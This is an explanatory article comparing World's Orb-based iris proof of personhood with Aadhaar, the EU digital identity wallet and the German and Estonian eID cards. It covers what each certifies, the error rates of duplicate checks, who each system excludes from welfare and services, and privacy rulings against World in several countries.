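# World's private iris-based ID compared with Aadhaar and other state digital identity systems

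## What World, Aadhaar, the EU wallet and national eID cards each certify

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, is a private project that gives people a digital credential, World ID, as evidence that they are human. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, builds it. For the strongest form of World ID, a device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and software checks that the person has not enrolled before.

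States have run digital identity systems for longer than World has. India's Aadhaar assigns a number to each resident who enrols and links it to the person's fingerprints, irises and face. Germany and Estonia issue identity cards with a chip that can be used online (eID cards). The European Union requires its 27 member states to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, by 24 December 2026.

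A World ID from an Orb certifies that its holder is a human who has enrolled only once, but not who that person is. Aadhaar certifies that the person presenting a particular number is the resident it belongs to. A state uses an EU wallet or a national eID card to vouch for facts about the holder, such as a name, an age or a qualification. Whether World could replace a state system, or the reverse, depends on which of these a service needs.

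### Four terms and a swimming pass

Suppose a town gives every resident one free pass to its swimming pool, and Maria applies for hers. The clerk checks her identity card for her name and address. The card is based on her *legal identity*, a state's recognition of who she is, on which rights and duties depend. The clerk then compares her photograph with those of all current pass holders, in case she already has a pass under another name. This is a *uniqueness check*. At the pool, an attendant compares Maria's face with the photograph on the pass. This is *authentication*, checking that the person presenting an ID is the one who received it.

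Now the town changes its rule to admit anybody, including visitors, as long as nobody gets two passes. The clerk no longer needs Maria's name or address and only has to compare her with earlier applicants. A pass without a name is then a *proof of personhood*, meaning evidence that it belongs to a unique human, without identifying that person.

A uniqueness check is much harder than authentication once a system has millions of members, because it compares each newcomer with everyone already in the system, while authentication compares one face with one photograph.

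Legal identity also requires identity proofing, which proof of personhood can skip. According to NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, identity proofing aims to make sure, to a stated level of confidence, that applicants are who they claim to be. People who verify at an Orb don't claim a particular identity, so there is no such claim to test, and the resulting credential can't do what a legal identity does. UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*, a summary of World Bank findings by the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, describes legal identity as the basis for secure access to services online and offline. A pension office, for example, has to know whose pension it is paying, but a ticket shop doesn't need to know who its buyers are to stop one of them from taking 400 seats.

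### World ID and its three levels

In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, described World ID as closer to a replacement for the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use against bots, than to a traditional identity system. People can get a World ID by taking a selfie, submitting a government document or visiting an Orb. Each company that accepts World ID decides which of these it requires.

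By October 2026 the levels had names that better described what each can show. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* lists them as Proof of Presence, Proof of Attributes and Proof of Human.

Proof of Presence uses a quick check on a phone to provide evidence that a person was there. World reserves the stronger claim, that the person is unique, for Proof of Human. This distinction used to be less clear. An older list in World ID's developer documentation put every level on one scale of "humanness", with a check for a unique mobile device at the bottom. That kind of check counts phones rather than people, and many people have two phones.

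Proof of Attributes relies on state-issued documents. The user scans one, and World ID can then confirm an age or a nationality to a service without passing on the user's name. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports that this began with passports and national IDs that have a readable chip, and rates the assurance as lower than the Orb's. World adds the privacy layer, but the issuing state supplies the fact and the authority behind it, so the credential is only as reliable as the document. Proof of Attributes is also weak evidence of uniqueness, because a person with two nationalities can hold two valid passports. World itself considers documents a poor basis for proof of personhood worldwide.

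To get Proof of Human, a person must let a device called the Orb photograph their face and irises. They don't have to give a name. They receive the credential on their phone, and in many countries they also get some of World's crypto token, WLD. World promises on its World ID product page that holders can prove they are a unique human "without revealing anything else".

A person could enrol honestly and then sell or lend the credential, so a uniqueness check at enrolment does not establish who is holding the phone a year later. World addresses this with Face Auth, a one-to-one comparison of the user's face with the face of the person who went to the Orb. A service that does not use Face Auth learns only that some unique human once enrolled.

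Most of the places that accept World ID are private online services, and several are still trying it out. Axios listed these in April 2026:

- Zoom planned to use it against deepfake impersonation on video calls.
- DocuSign was testing it as a sign that a human stands behind a digital signature.
- Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States.
- The software companies Okta and Vercel were working with World on ways to show that a person had approved an AI agent's actions.

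In October World moved towards finance with a set of tools for banks that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents, as Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. These tools can help a bank prevent fraud, but it is still legally required to know its customers by name. World's developer documentation states that World ID "is not KYC" ("know your customer").

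Each company picks the level of verification it requires, so "verified with World ID" has no fixed meaning. It may mean an Orb visit on one site and a selfie on another, and a user who sees the label on someone else's profile can't tell which without knowing the site's policy.

### Aadhaar

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body, issues Aadhaar numbers to residents, whether or not they are citizens. An adult who enrols gives a name, date of birth, gender and address, and an operator records their ten fingerprints, both irises and face. UIDAI compares these biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled and, if it finds no match, issues a 12-digit number.

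Aadhaar and the Orb both start with a uniqueness check on a very large population. World attaches no name to the result, while UIDAI attaches a name, an address and a permanent number. A bank or a ration shop can then send UIDAI the number with a fingerprint, an iris or face image, or a one-time code, and UIDAI replies whether they match. With the holder's consent, UIDAI can also supply the personal details on file. Aadhaar is not proof of citizenship, and UIDAI's reply does not establish whether the holder may vote.

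Aadhaar is used well beyond welfare offices. According to The Pioneer's *Aadhaar App crosses 3.1 crore downloads in 5 months of launch* (2026; a crore is ten million), people can use UIDAI's new app to check in at hotels, enter events and register at hospitals, and companies can use it to verify gig workers. The app also offers face verification for "proof of presence". World uses the same phrase for its selfie level, but its check shows only that some person is present, whereas Aadhaar's identifies a particular, known resident.

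### The EU wallet and the cards behind it

A 2024 EU regulation requires each member state to provide at least one digital identity wallet, though residents don't have to use it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Latvia's wallet is to hold digital versions of an identity card, a driving licence, a disability certificate and education records, with state registers confirming what each document entitles its holder to. A wallet holds statements that public bodies and other recognised issuers already make about a person, and does not create a new identity. People usually set one up with an eID card or a similar national credential. From late 2027, the regulation will require banks and other private services that must use strong identification for their customers to accept the wallet.

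Most EU member states are late in delivering their wallets. Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported that Romania had launched its ROWallet by the start of September 2026. Two weeks later, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three states that had delivered a wallet and 24 that would miss the deadline. On 2 December, Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official in charge of digital transformation, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected a launch in the first half of 2027. Euronews and Ozols may differ over what counts as delivery, because the European Commission is still working on the requirements for certifying wallets, and a state can release an app before anyone has certified it. Either way, in December 2026 the wallet is still only planned for most Europeans, and the national eID card is the working system.

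The local citizens' office issues Germany's eID card after the applicant provides documents, a photograph and two fingerprints. To use it online, the holder puts the card against a phone and types a six-digit PIN. The online service needs a government permit that lists the data it may read, and the card releases only those fields. The card can confirm that someone is over 18 without giving their birth date. It can also produce a different pseudonym for each service, so a website can recognise a returning card without learning whose it is. Its uses include dealing with public offices and opening bank accounts.

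Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board issues an identity card that citizens living in the country must have from the age of 15. The card's chip uses one PIN for logging in and another for signing documents, and its signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Estonians can also vote online with the card. At each login, the service receives the holder's name and personal code, a lifelong number that banks, doctors and the tax office all use. A German service may receive only the holder's age bracket.

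| System | Issuer | What a person hands over | What they receive | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID (Orb level) | World | Images of face and irises | Credential on a phone | A human who has enrolled once |
| Aadhaar | UIDAI | Personal details, fingerprints, irises, face | 12-digit number | The resident with this number |
| EU wallet | Each member state | An existing national eID | App with official documents | Facts that recognised issuers vouch for |
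| German eID card | Local citizens' office | Documents, photograph, two fingerprints | Chip card with a PIN | Chosen facts, such as name or age |
| Estonian eID card | Police and Border Guard Board | Documents, photograph, fingerprints | Chip card with two PINs | Name and lifelong personal code |

The German pseudonym suggests that a state can move from legal identity to proof of personhood more easily than World can move in the other direction. A state that already has its residents' identities on record can issue a credential that withholds their names, which comes close to a proof of personhood. The German pseudonym falls short because it is tied to the card, so a person who replaces the card gets a new pseudonym. It also doesn't establish uniqueness across countries, since no authority checks whether a person with a German card also holds an Estonian one. World's uniqueness check could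 in principle cover everyone on Earth, but an iris image doesn't show a person's name or pension entitlement, and World has to rely on state documents to add such facts.

### How many people each system reaches

World had about 17.9 million sign-ups in April 2026, according to company figures reported by Axios. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider, specifies that these people had verified at an Orb and compares the total with the company's goal of one billion at its 2023 launch. World had therefore reached 1.8% of its goal in roughly three years. Only about 1.1 million of the sign-ups were in North America, the main market for several of the new partners. The World ID app has since become available in more than 150 countries, but users still need access to an Orb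 to verify, so the app's availability is a poor guide to how many people hold a Proof of Human.

UIDAI has issued well over a billion Aadhaar numbers, but how much people use them may be more telling. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) quotes UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, as saying that the system handled about 100 million authentications a day in September and is being prepared for 250 to 300 million. More than 600 entities use it. At the September rate, Aadhaar processes as many authentications in a little over four hours as World had enrolled people by April, though one resident may authenticate several times a day. The newer Aadhaar app has nearly 60 million downloads, so most Aadhaar holders still don't use it.

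The number of people enrolled in an identity system is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. World has enrolled about thirteen times as many people as live in Estonia, but losing a World ID would for now mean losing little more than a badge on a dating profile or a place in a ticket queue. An Estonian without the national eID card would struggle with ordinary dealings with the state.

### Three tests for all of them

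The systems certify different things, so it would make little sense to rank them by how much they prove. Three tests apply to all of them, however. The first is who can use the system, since it could exclude a labourer whose fingerprints have worn smooth or someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest Orb. The second is what happens to the data, because people can replace a stolen password but not an iris. The third is who is responsible for errors. When a system wrongly rejects someone or accepts an impostor, somebody must have the power and the duty to correct the mistake.

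## Enrolling each person once, and who is left out

UIDAI and World each built a biometric registry to catch people who apply twice, while the EU wallet relies on documents that member states have already issued. A registry can shut out people whose biometrics it can't read or who can't reach a scanner, while relying on documents shuts out people who don't have any.

### World's case against state documents

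World gave its reasons for building a registry in its white paper, and WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* reproduces the relevant chapter from an early edition. World claims that more than half of the world's people have no ID that a service can verify digitally. It also considers documents too easy to fake. Where an ID has no chip, verification firms often rely on outdated credit-bureau data and can't ask the issuing state whether the document is genuine. Criminals also sell fake IDs and the real personal data that goes into them. World adds that nobody can reliably match documents across countries, because names and addresses change and a renewed passport has a new number.

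Even if every country issued forgery-proof passports, the matching problem would remain. Somebody would still have to discover that Ana Silva in Lisbon and Ana Souza in São Paulo are the same woman, and no authority holds both records.

The coverage claim looks out of date. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin developer argues against selfie biometrics as effective proof of humanity* gives an earlier version of the sum, adding a billion people without any ID to 3.4 billion whose IDs can't be checked digitally. The World Bank's 2025 data put the number without official ID at 800 million, down from 850 million in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. UN ESCAP noted that the same data show 2.9 billion people without a digital ID for online transactions. That is a huge gap, but at about 35% of the world's population it is well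 short of half.

Estimates of how many people lack a digital identity depend on the definition, and the World Bank acknowledges that no single, globally recognised measure exists. In an older edition of its *ID4D Global Dataset*, it estimated that at least 1.25 billion people had no digitally verifiable identity and at least 3.3 billion had no government-recognised digital identity for secure online transactions. World may still be right about the documents it most needs, which have a chip that a phone can read and are much rarer than ordinary IDs.

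World added in a March 2026 post, *Private Proof of Human*, that government IDs "create surveillance risks". A World developer had earlier argued that governments with large surveillance networks could use central databases to track what people do with their IDs. This is a fair worry about Aadhaar, where a bank or ration shop sends its query to UIDAI, but it is less convincing as an objection to all state IDs. World's own white paper describes how a passport chip could support a proof of uniqueness without revealing personal details, and the German eID card's pseudonyms already limit tracking.

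### How World and UIDAI look for duplicates

An Orb photographs both eyes in infrared light. Software labels each pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on, and discards images that are blurred or show too little of the iris. It then unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle, which reduces the effect of a wide pupil or a tilted head. Filters that respond to lines and edges produce two bits at each point of the rectangle. The result is an iris code, a string of more than 10,000 zeros and ones.

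The software compares two codes by calculating the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, as two long series of coin tosses would. The software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, which lowers the average distance for different eyes to 0.45. Two images of the same eye generally have a distance below 0.3. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another chapter of the white paper, puts the chance of two different eyes scoring below 0.38 at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in six million.

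If a new iris code matches any earlier one, World does not issue a new World ID. Several computers compare the codes using separate encrypted fragments and reveal only whether there is a match, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025).

World could treat two enrollments as the same person if either eye matched, or only if both did. The either-eye rule catches more repeat applicants, but with a one-in-six-million chance of a false match each time two eyes are compared, it would wrongly reject nearly every newcomer once 18 million people had enrolled. The white paper therefore concludes that a system for billions must require both eyes to match. Under that rule, a person enrolling a second time gets through if either eye fails to match. The white paper cites a 4.5% chance that one leading commercial algorithm will miss a true match on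 a single eye. If the two eyes fail independently, nearly 9% of repeat applicants would escape detection. World reports much lower miss rates for its own algorithm.

For Aadhaar, the enrolment software checks the quality of each fingerprint, iris and face image before encrypting the file. UIDAI's 2012 paper *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* describes the duplicate check that follows. UIDAI's servers first look for obvious duplicates in names, birth dates and addresses. Matching systems from three suppliers then search for biometric matches. If they find one, a member of staff reviews it before UIDAI refuses a number. By the end of 2011, the systems were making 100 trillion comparisons a day to issue a million Aadhaar numbers.

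UIDAI added iris scans because an expert committee had warned in 2009 that manual work wears down fingerprints. In a trial with 40,000 people, fingerprints and iris scans together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone.

An EU wallet needs no such registry. A member state already has records of whom it has issued an eID to, and it can attach the wallet to that identity. This works within one country as long as its records are sound. Like the German pseudonym, though, it can't guarantee one credential per person across borders. The EU could match identities between member states, but that still wouldn't cover most of the world.

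### The odds of a wrongful rejection

As a registry grows, a newcomer is more likely to be falsely matched with someone already in it. If *p* is the chance that two different people match and *N* people have enrolled, the newcomer's risk of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When this risk is small, it is very close to *N* × *p*.

The best value World quotes for *p* is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 40 trillion. With 18 million people enrolled, roughly today's number, a newcomer's risk of being wrongly rejected is 18 million × 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 2 million. With a billion enrolled, it rises to 1 in 40,000. Adding up everyone's risk gives about four wrongful rejections among the first 18 million people and 12,500 among the first billion.

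This false-match rate is excellent if it holds outside the laboratory. It appears to have been calculated rather than measured by counting errors, since squaring the white paper's single-eye rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ gives almost the same number. Squaring assumes that false matches in the left and right eyes are independent, but drooping eyelids, for example, could hide part of both irises and make both comparisons less reliable.

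World tested its algorithm on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people, and WorldDAO reports no errors. The subjects were project contributors and paid participants, and World collected none of the images during ordinary sign-ups. Finding no errors in 2.5 million comparisons can make an error rate much above one in a million unlikely, but it can't confirm a rate of one in 40 trillion. The 303 people form only about 46,000 pairs, so many of the comparisons are between people who had already been compared.

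UIDAI measured its error rate on real enrolments by running 4 million searches against 84 million enrolled residents, according to *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, a set of slides by Nadhamuni, its then head of technology. The system wrongly flagged a duplicate in 2,309 searches, which UIDAI published as a rate of 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,700. UIDAI also estimated that the system missed 0.035% of true duplicates.

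UIDAI's 1 in 1,700 is the risk for a whole search of 84 million people, while World's 1 in 40 trillion is the risk for one comparison, so the gap between them does not mean that World is billions of times more accurate. In *Biometric identification*, an analysis for India's Centre for Internet and Society, Mathews converted UIDAI's result into a rate of about 6.9 × 10⁻¹² per comparison. This was almost six times the rate Mathews derived from the scanners' specifications, so the equipment performed worse in the field than expected, and World's could too.

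The table applies three rates to registries of different sizes. The middle rate comes from World's early, deliberately cautious assumption that outdoor use would produce one false match in a million per eye.

| People already enrolled | World's quoted best rate | World's early cautious assumption | Rate Mathews inferred for Aadhaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
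| 84 million | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 150 |

Even the converted rates aren't fully comparable. UIDAI had to enrol everyone, including people with poor images, whereas the Orb's software rejects poor images before any comparison. That lowers the false match rate, but some people may then be unable to provide an acceptable image. The two organisations also treat a match differently. UIDAI's 0.057% covers cases sent for manual review, about 570 a day at the enrolment rate of the time, and UIDAI claimed that after review it wrongly refused a negligible number of people. World's check returns only a match or no match, with no name or photograph, so a reviewer would have much less evidence to use.

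Mathews expected the review burden to grow quickly, with about 82,000 false alarms among the last 10 million of 1.2 billion residents to enroll. Nadhamuni thought UIDAI could keep error rates low as the registry grew. Mathews's forecast assumes a constant error rate per comparison, but UIDAI could have lowered that rate with better algorithms.

### Who loses out under Aadhaar

Physical limitations keep very few people from enrolling in Aadhaar. In 2012 UIDAI could capture neither usable fingerprints nor usable iris scans from 0.14% of people, and its policy was to check them by other means and enrol them anyway. UIDAI (2012) presented this as an answer to fears that biometrics would not work for India's many farm workers. But 0.14% of 1.2 billion people is about 1.7 million, all of whom depend on the exception procedure.

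More of the harm occurs later, at authentication. Enrolment can use ten fingerprints and two irises, but a ration shop may have only a fingerprint reader and a weak internet connection. The best evidence on the consequences comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), a study of the subsidised grain provided through the Public Distribution System (PDS) in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India.

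In 2016 Jharkhand began to require beneficiaries to authenticate with Aadhaar at the ration shop. Researchers arranged for the state to introduce the rule in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The rule took effect first in 87 sub-districts, and the other 45 served as the comparison group. The rule alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that disappears before it reaches the people entitled to it. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

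In 2017 the state used the shops' electronic records to estimate how much grain each dealer should have left, then reduced deliveries accordingly. Leakage fell sharply, but beneficiaries also received less. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The state was also cancelling ration cards it believed belonged to "ghosts". The Wire reported the researchers' finding that close to 88% of the cancelled cards had belonged to genuine households.

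Economists have argued over how to present these results. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder by Drèze and co-authors, objected to summaries that implied there was experimental evidence that biometric authentication had cut leakage. The rejoinder is right on this point. The authentication rule was randomly assigned and did not cut leakage. Leakage fell later, at the same time as a reform that the state did not randomise. A government could try the stock controls without requiring a fingerprint for food, though it would need some other reliable record of sales.

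Jharkhand's rollout was unusually harsh, so its numbers are a poor guide to India as a whole. For *State of Aadhaar* (2019), Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues surveyed 147,868 people briefly and another 19,209 in depth. They found that 0.8% of people had lost access to a key welfare service for Aadhaar-related reasons and 3.3% for other reasons. In the government's rural jobs programme, 1% of job-card holders had failed to get work on their last attempt because of Aadhaar and 31% for other reasons. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network India funded the survey, which relied on people knowing why an official had turned them away, and many pensioners did not.

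In the same survey, 1.5% of ration users failed biometric authentication on their last visit and went home without food, while 3.2% failed and received their ration anyway. Roughly two thirds of the people whose scans failed therefore still got food, so whether people go without depends heavily on what the shopkeeper does after a failed scan. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards for people whose scans fail first among their recommendations for biometric welfare programmes.

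In programmes this large, even a low failure rate affects many people. An earlier survey of three states implied that Aadhaar-related problems kept about 2 million people a month from their rations, according to Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar*, although shortages and absent dealers kept many more from theirs. These surveys are at least seven years old, and UIDAI has since expanded face authentication, so they can't establish today's failure rate. At September 2026's volume of about 100 million authentications a day, each percentage point of failure would mean about a million failed attempts daily, though some of those people would succeed on a second try.

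Totapally and colleagues found that Aadhaar was the first ID of any kind for 8% of people, and that 49% had used it to obtain at least one service for the first time. However, 30% of homeless people and 27% of third-gender residents still had no Aadhaar, compared with 8% of the whole population.

### Who can't get a World ID

No independent study appears to have measured who tries and fails to get an Orb-level World ID, and World has not published a failure rate for ordinary sign-ups. The likely barriers are still easy to identify.

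An applicant first has to reach an Orb. Buterin's 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* described a plan to put large numbers of them in public places around the world. Three years later coverage is still patchy, and it can shrink as well as grow. Biometric Update's *proof of personhood* page lists a launch in Rome under a headline about scans being "undone" in another country. Only Tools for Humanity distributes Orbs, so someone in a town without one can't go to a local office instead, as an Indian resident can for Aadhaar.

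The applicant also needs a smartphone to hold the credential. This weakens World's argument about coverage, since people without documents often also lack phones or data. Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap* cites an estimate that 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet access, more than the 2.9 billion without an online digital ID. World enrolls only adults, while three quarters of Indian children had an Aadhaar number by 2019.

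Some people will reach the Orb and fail the scan. UIDAI's 2012 data suggest the possible scale. The agency got poor-quality iris images from 3.0% of people, but poor images of both irises and fingers from only 0.23%. The Orb can't fall back on fingerprints, but its camera is much better than those in most iris scanners, so its failure rate could be far below 3%. Blindness doesn't necessarily rule a person out, since UIDAI captured irises from many blind people in its trials. Ethnicity may also matter less than it does in face recognition. *Ethnicity and Iris Uniqueness* found that iris patterns in a West African population resisted false matches as well as those of other groups, though this doesn't establish how often a camera fails to get a usable image.

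### Life without an EU wallet

The EU wallet also needs a smartphone. An elderly man with an identity card and only a push-button phone can prove who he is at a counter but can't use the wallet.

The EU's 2024 regulation forbids anyone to restrict or disadvantage people who don't use its digital identity wallet when they seek public or private services, look for work or do business. Other existing means of identification must remain available. World's terms place no equivalent duty on websites that accept World ID, and each site decides whether to offer another way to get access.

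India's experience suggests that such a rule needs enforcement. Even after the Supreme Court had limited mandatory use of Aadhaar, more than half of the people who gave it for a bank account or SIM card told Totapally and colleagues that the provider would accept nothing else. European banks and offices could also start refusing alternatives once most of their customers have wallets, because keeping a second procedure costs money. Too few wallets are in use to tell yet whether they will.

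### What a failure costs

A failed Aadhaar check can leave a family without grain for the month or a labourer without paid work. An exclusion rate below 1% can still do serious damage because the people most exposed to these errors often have the least savings to get them through.

A person whom World turns away loses some WLD in countries where World offers it, and perhaps access to an online service that requires an Orb-level credential. On present uses, that is a much smaller loss than being refused rations, so a higher error rate would be tolerable unless essential services began to require World ID. *The Orb's Eye*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that denying people access through such a system could disrupt healthcare, finance and transport. A hospital or bank that accepted only World ID would need a fallback for people who fail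 the scan, just as a ration shop does.

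## Consent, stored data and tracing

Many data protection laws let an organisation process biometrics if the person freely agrees. World relies on this agreement and has often paid people who gave it. Aadhaar holders also have to agree before an organisation authenticates them, but they can lose their rations if they refuse.

### Payment and dependence

Aadhaar puts more pressure on consent than World does. World offers about $50 in tokens for an iris scan, and a labourer who is short of money can refuse and be no worse off than before. If the same labourer refuses to give the fingerprint required to collect rations, the household loses food to which it is already entitled. The Aadhaar Act requires consent for each authentication but also lets the government make Aadhaar a condition of welfare benefits, so Indian law doesn't really depend on that consent.

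A payment can still distort a choice. Someone who needs $50 this week may give little thought to what could happen to their iris code in 20 years. But people also accept money for clinical trials and dangerous jobs, and banning payment would remove an option that some poor people would knowingly choose. Whether payment undermines consent depends largely on what people understood when they agreed, and authorities in three places found that World had explained very little.

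### Rulings in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines

Investigators from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) made ten covert visits to six World sites in December 2023 and January 2024, then returned with court warrants. According to PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* (2024), World had scanned 8,302 people in the city. Its privacy notice and consent form weren't available in Chinese. Staff didn't explain these documents or the risks, or check that people were adults.

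In May 2024 the commissioner, Ada Chung Lai-ling, ruled that World had collected the data unfairly, because it made the scan a condition of receiving tokens but didn't give people enough information to make a real choice. She also objected to World keeping images for up to ten years to train its software, and ordered it to stop scanning in Hong Kong. The Worldcoin Foundation, the non-profit behind the project, replied that it operated lawfully, according to Blockhead's *Hong Kong Cracks Down on Worldcoin's Data Collection Practices* (2024).

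*Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, reports that more than 350,000 people in Kenya signed up within a week of the launch, and that each received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. Five civil society groups went to court. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court accused the companies of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens" and held that the consent was invalid.

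The judge reasons briefly that people did not consent freely because the tokens may have put pressure on them, but she does not examine why particular people signed up. She also found that local agents had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf, and that World had treated a single agreement as covering several uses of the data. These findings would have undermined the consent even if World had paid nothing.

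The companies had also defied the Kenyan regulator, which told them in June 2022 to restrict their data processing. In September their lawyer replied by email that they would carry on. In court they argued that people had taken part voluntarily and with enough information, and that they had submitted the required privacy risk assessment.

The court gave them seven days to erase the Kenyan data. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The ruling still allows World to return to Kenya if it carries out an adequate assessment and doesn't use tokens to obtain consent.

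The Philippine privacy commission had better evidence of people's motives. Its 66-page order, dated 23 September 2025 and published in October, cites sworn statements from users, one of whom said they registered only because of the promise of money. According to BitPinas' summary of the order, *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, World showed people a 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan. The commission told World to stop scanning and to remove its app from Philippine app stores. It later warned of "consent by necessity, not choice", in a statement covered by Daily Tribune's *NPC* (2025).

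World's local operator, Ryuji Wolf, called the order a "surprising reversal" after working closely with regulators and said the company would ask the commission to reconsider. World complained that the order followed a year-long compliance process, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).

The Hong Kong and Philippine regulators both considered the scans excessive, partly because staff could see that an applicant was human. This is the weakest part of their reasoning, because staff can't see whether the same person has already enrolled in another city. World needs a way to check for that, but it still has to show that the check must involve irises.

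World has since changed what it offers in some places. For a planned relaunch in Spain in 2026, it replaced tokens with benefits such as digital subscriptions. A free subscription is still an inducement, but probably a weaker one than cash for someone who can't pay the rent.

### From the Orb to a website

World says the Orb encrypts a person's images with that person's own key, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. The Philippine commission found the deletion claim unproven. World had supplied no technical proof, and one of its consent forms allowed it to keep image data for up to ten years. World has since published the Orb's hardware design so that outsiders can audit it. This helps, but as Buterin warned in 2023, it is hard to verify that a particular Orb was built as designed.

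The iris code, by contrast, goes in fragments to the separate parties that run the duplicate check, a method called multi-party computation. For example, someone could hide the digit 1 by picking two random digits, say 7 and 5, and then choosing 9 as the third so that the sum, 21, ends in 1. Anyone who sees only two of the three digits learns nothing about the original digit, but the three holders can still do arithmetic on their digits and combine only the results.

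*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a more tightly checked enrolment protocol, says that World's published method assumes every party follows the protocol and a majority are honest. If most of the parties secretly pooled their fragments, the method would no longer protect the codes, so its privacy depends partly on who those parties are and how independent they remain.

When the user visits a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret key for one of the World IDs on the list, without revealing which one. In the original design, the proof also includes a code that stays the same at one service but differs at every other. A ticket shop can therefore recognise a returning customer but can't match its codes with a dating site's. This makes the credential itself unlinkable across services, but the two sites can still link a user who gives both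 the same email address.

Face checks after enrolment could change this flow of data. As documented, World's Face Auth compares faces on the phone, but Wang and colleagues also describe a draft design that would send images to a protected area of a cloud server.

### Are split iris codes anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover anonymous data, so if the fragments are anonymous, people have no right under it to have them erased. World argues that its method anonymises the iris code as soon as it leaves the Orb. It also argued in its risk assessments that the GDPR's special rules for biometrics don't apply, because World checks whether people are unique and does not identify them.

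Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, provisionally rejected the second argument in February 2026, when World was about to reopen in Barcelona. The AEPD had ordered the company to stop scanning in March 2024. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the AEPD reasoned that the Orb takes images of a bodily feature and processes them into a code that can single out one person, which appears to meet the legal definition of biometric data.

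World can reasonably argue that each fragment, considered separately, isn't personal data, because a party that holds only one can't tell whose it is. The EU's Court of Justice also held in September 2025 that coded data aren't always personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify the people concerned.

The case is weaker for the system as a whole, because the parties cooperate at every enrolment to recognise people who have already enrolled. Buterin pointed out that anyone who could scan a person's iris and query the registry could find out whether that person had enrolled. Multi-party computation can restrict who makes such queries and how often, but the registry must still be able to answer them.

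The AEPD also questioned World's claim that users control their own data. The company says the encrypted images stay on "your device", but in practice they are in its app, and users may need that app to access them. The authority added that World had to consider whether a method without biometrics could work as well, and that its privacy documents didn't properly explain the legal basis for the processing.

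The warning carried no fine and did not ban the relaunch. Burt (2026), in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*, reported that Yoti, another private identity company, was withdrawing its app from Spain while it appealed against an AEPD fine of €950,000.

### Erasure and the one-person rule

The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, leads supervision of World in the EU and began investigating it in April 2023. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) announced a Europe-wide order agreed with the other European authorities concerned. Within a month of the order taking effect, World must provide a deletion procedure that complies with the GDPR. It must also obtain explicit consent for certain steps and delete some older records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company told BayLDA it would appeal.

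Letting people erase their iris codes makes it hard to limit each person to one ID. Suppose Maria enrols with World, uses her World ID to buy the four concert tickets allowed per person, and then asks World to delete her iris code. If World deletes the code but leaves her credential working, she can return to an Orb, get a second credential and buy four more tickets.

World could cancel the old credential at the same time, so Maria would never hold two at once. But her new credential would produce a new code at the ticket shop, which would treat her as a new customer and sell her four more tickets. A waiting period would slow her down, but World could enforce it only by keeping some record of her irises while she waited.

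Wang and colleagues describe how a technical fault can create the same weakness. If a server reports adding someone to the registry but secretly drops the entry, that person can pass the uniqueness check again. Lawful erasure has the same effect, so the Kenyans whose data World deleted could in principle enrol again. Any whose old credentials still worked would then have two.

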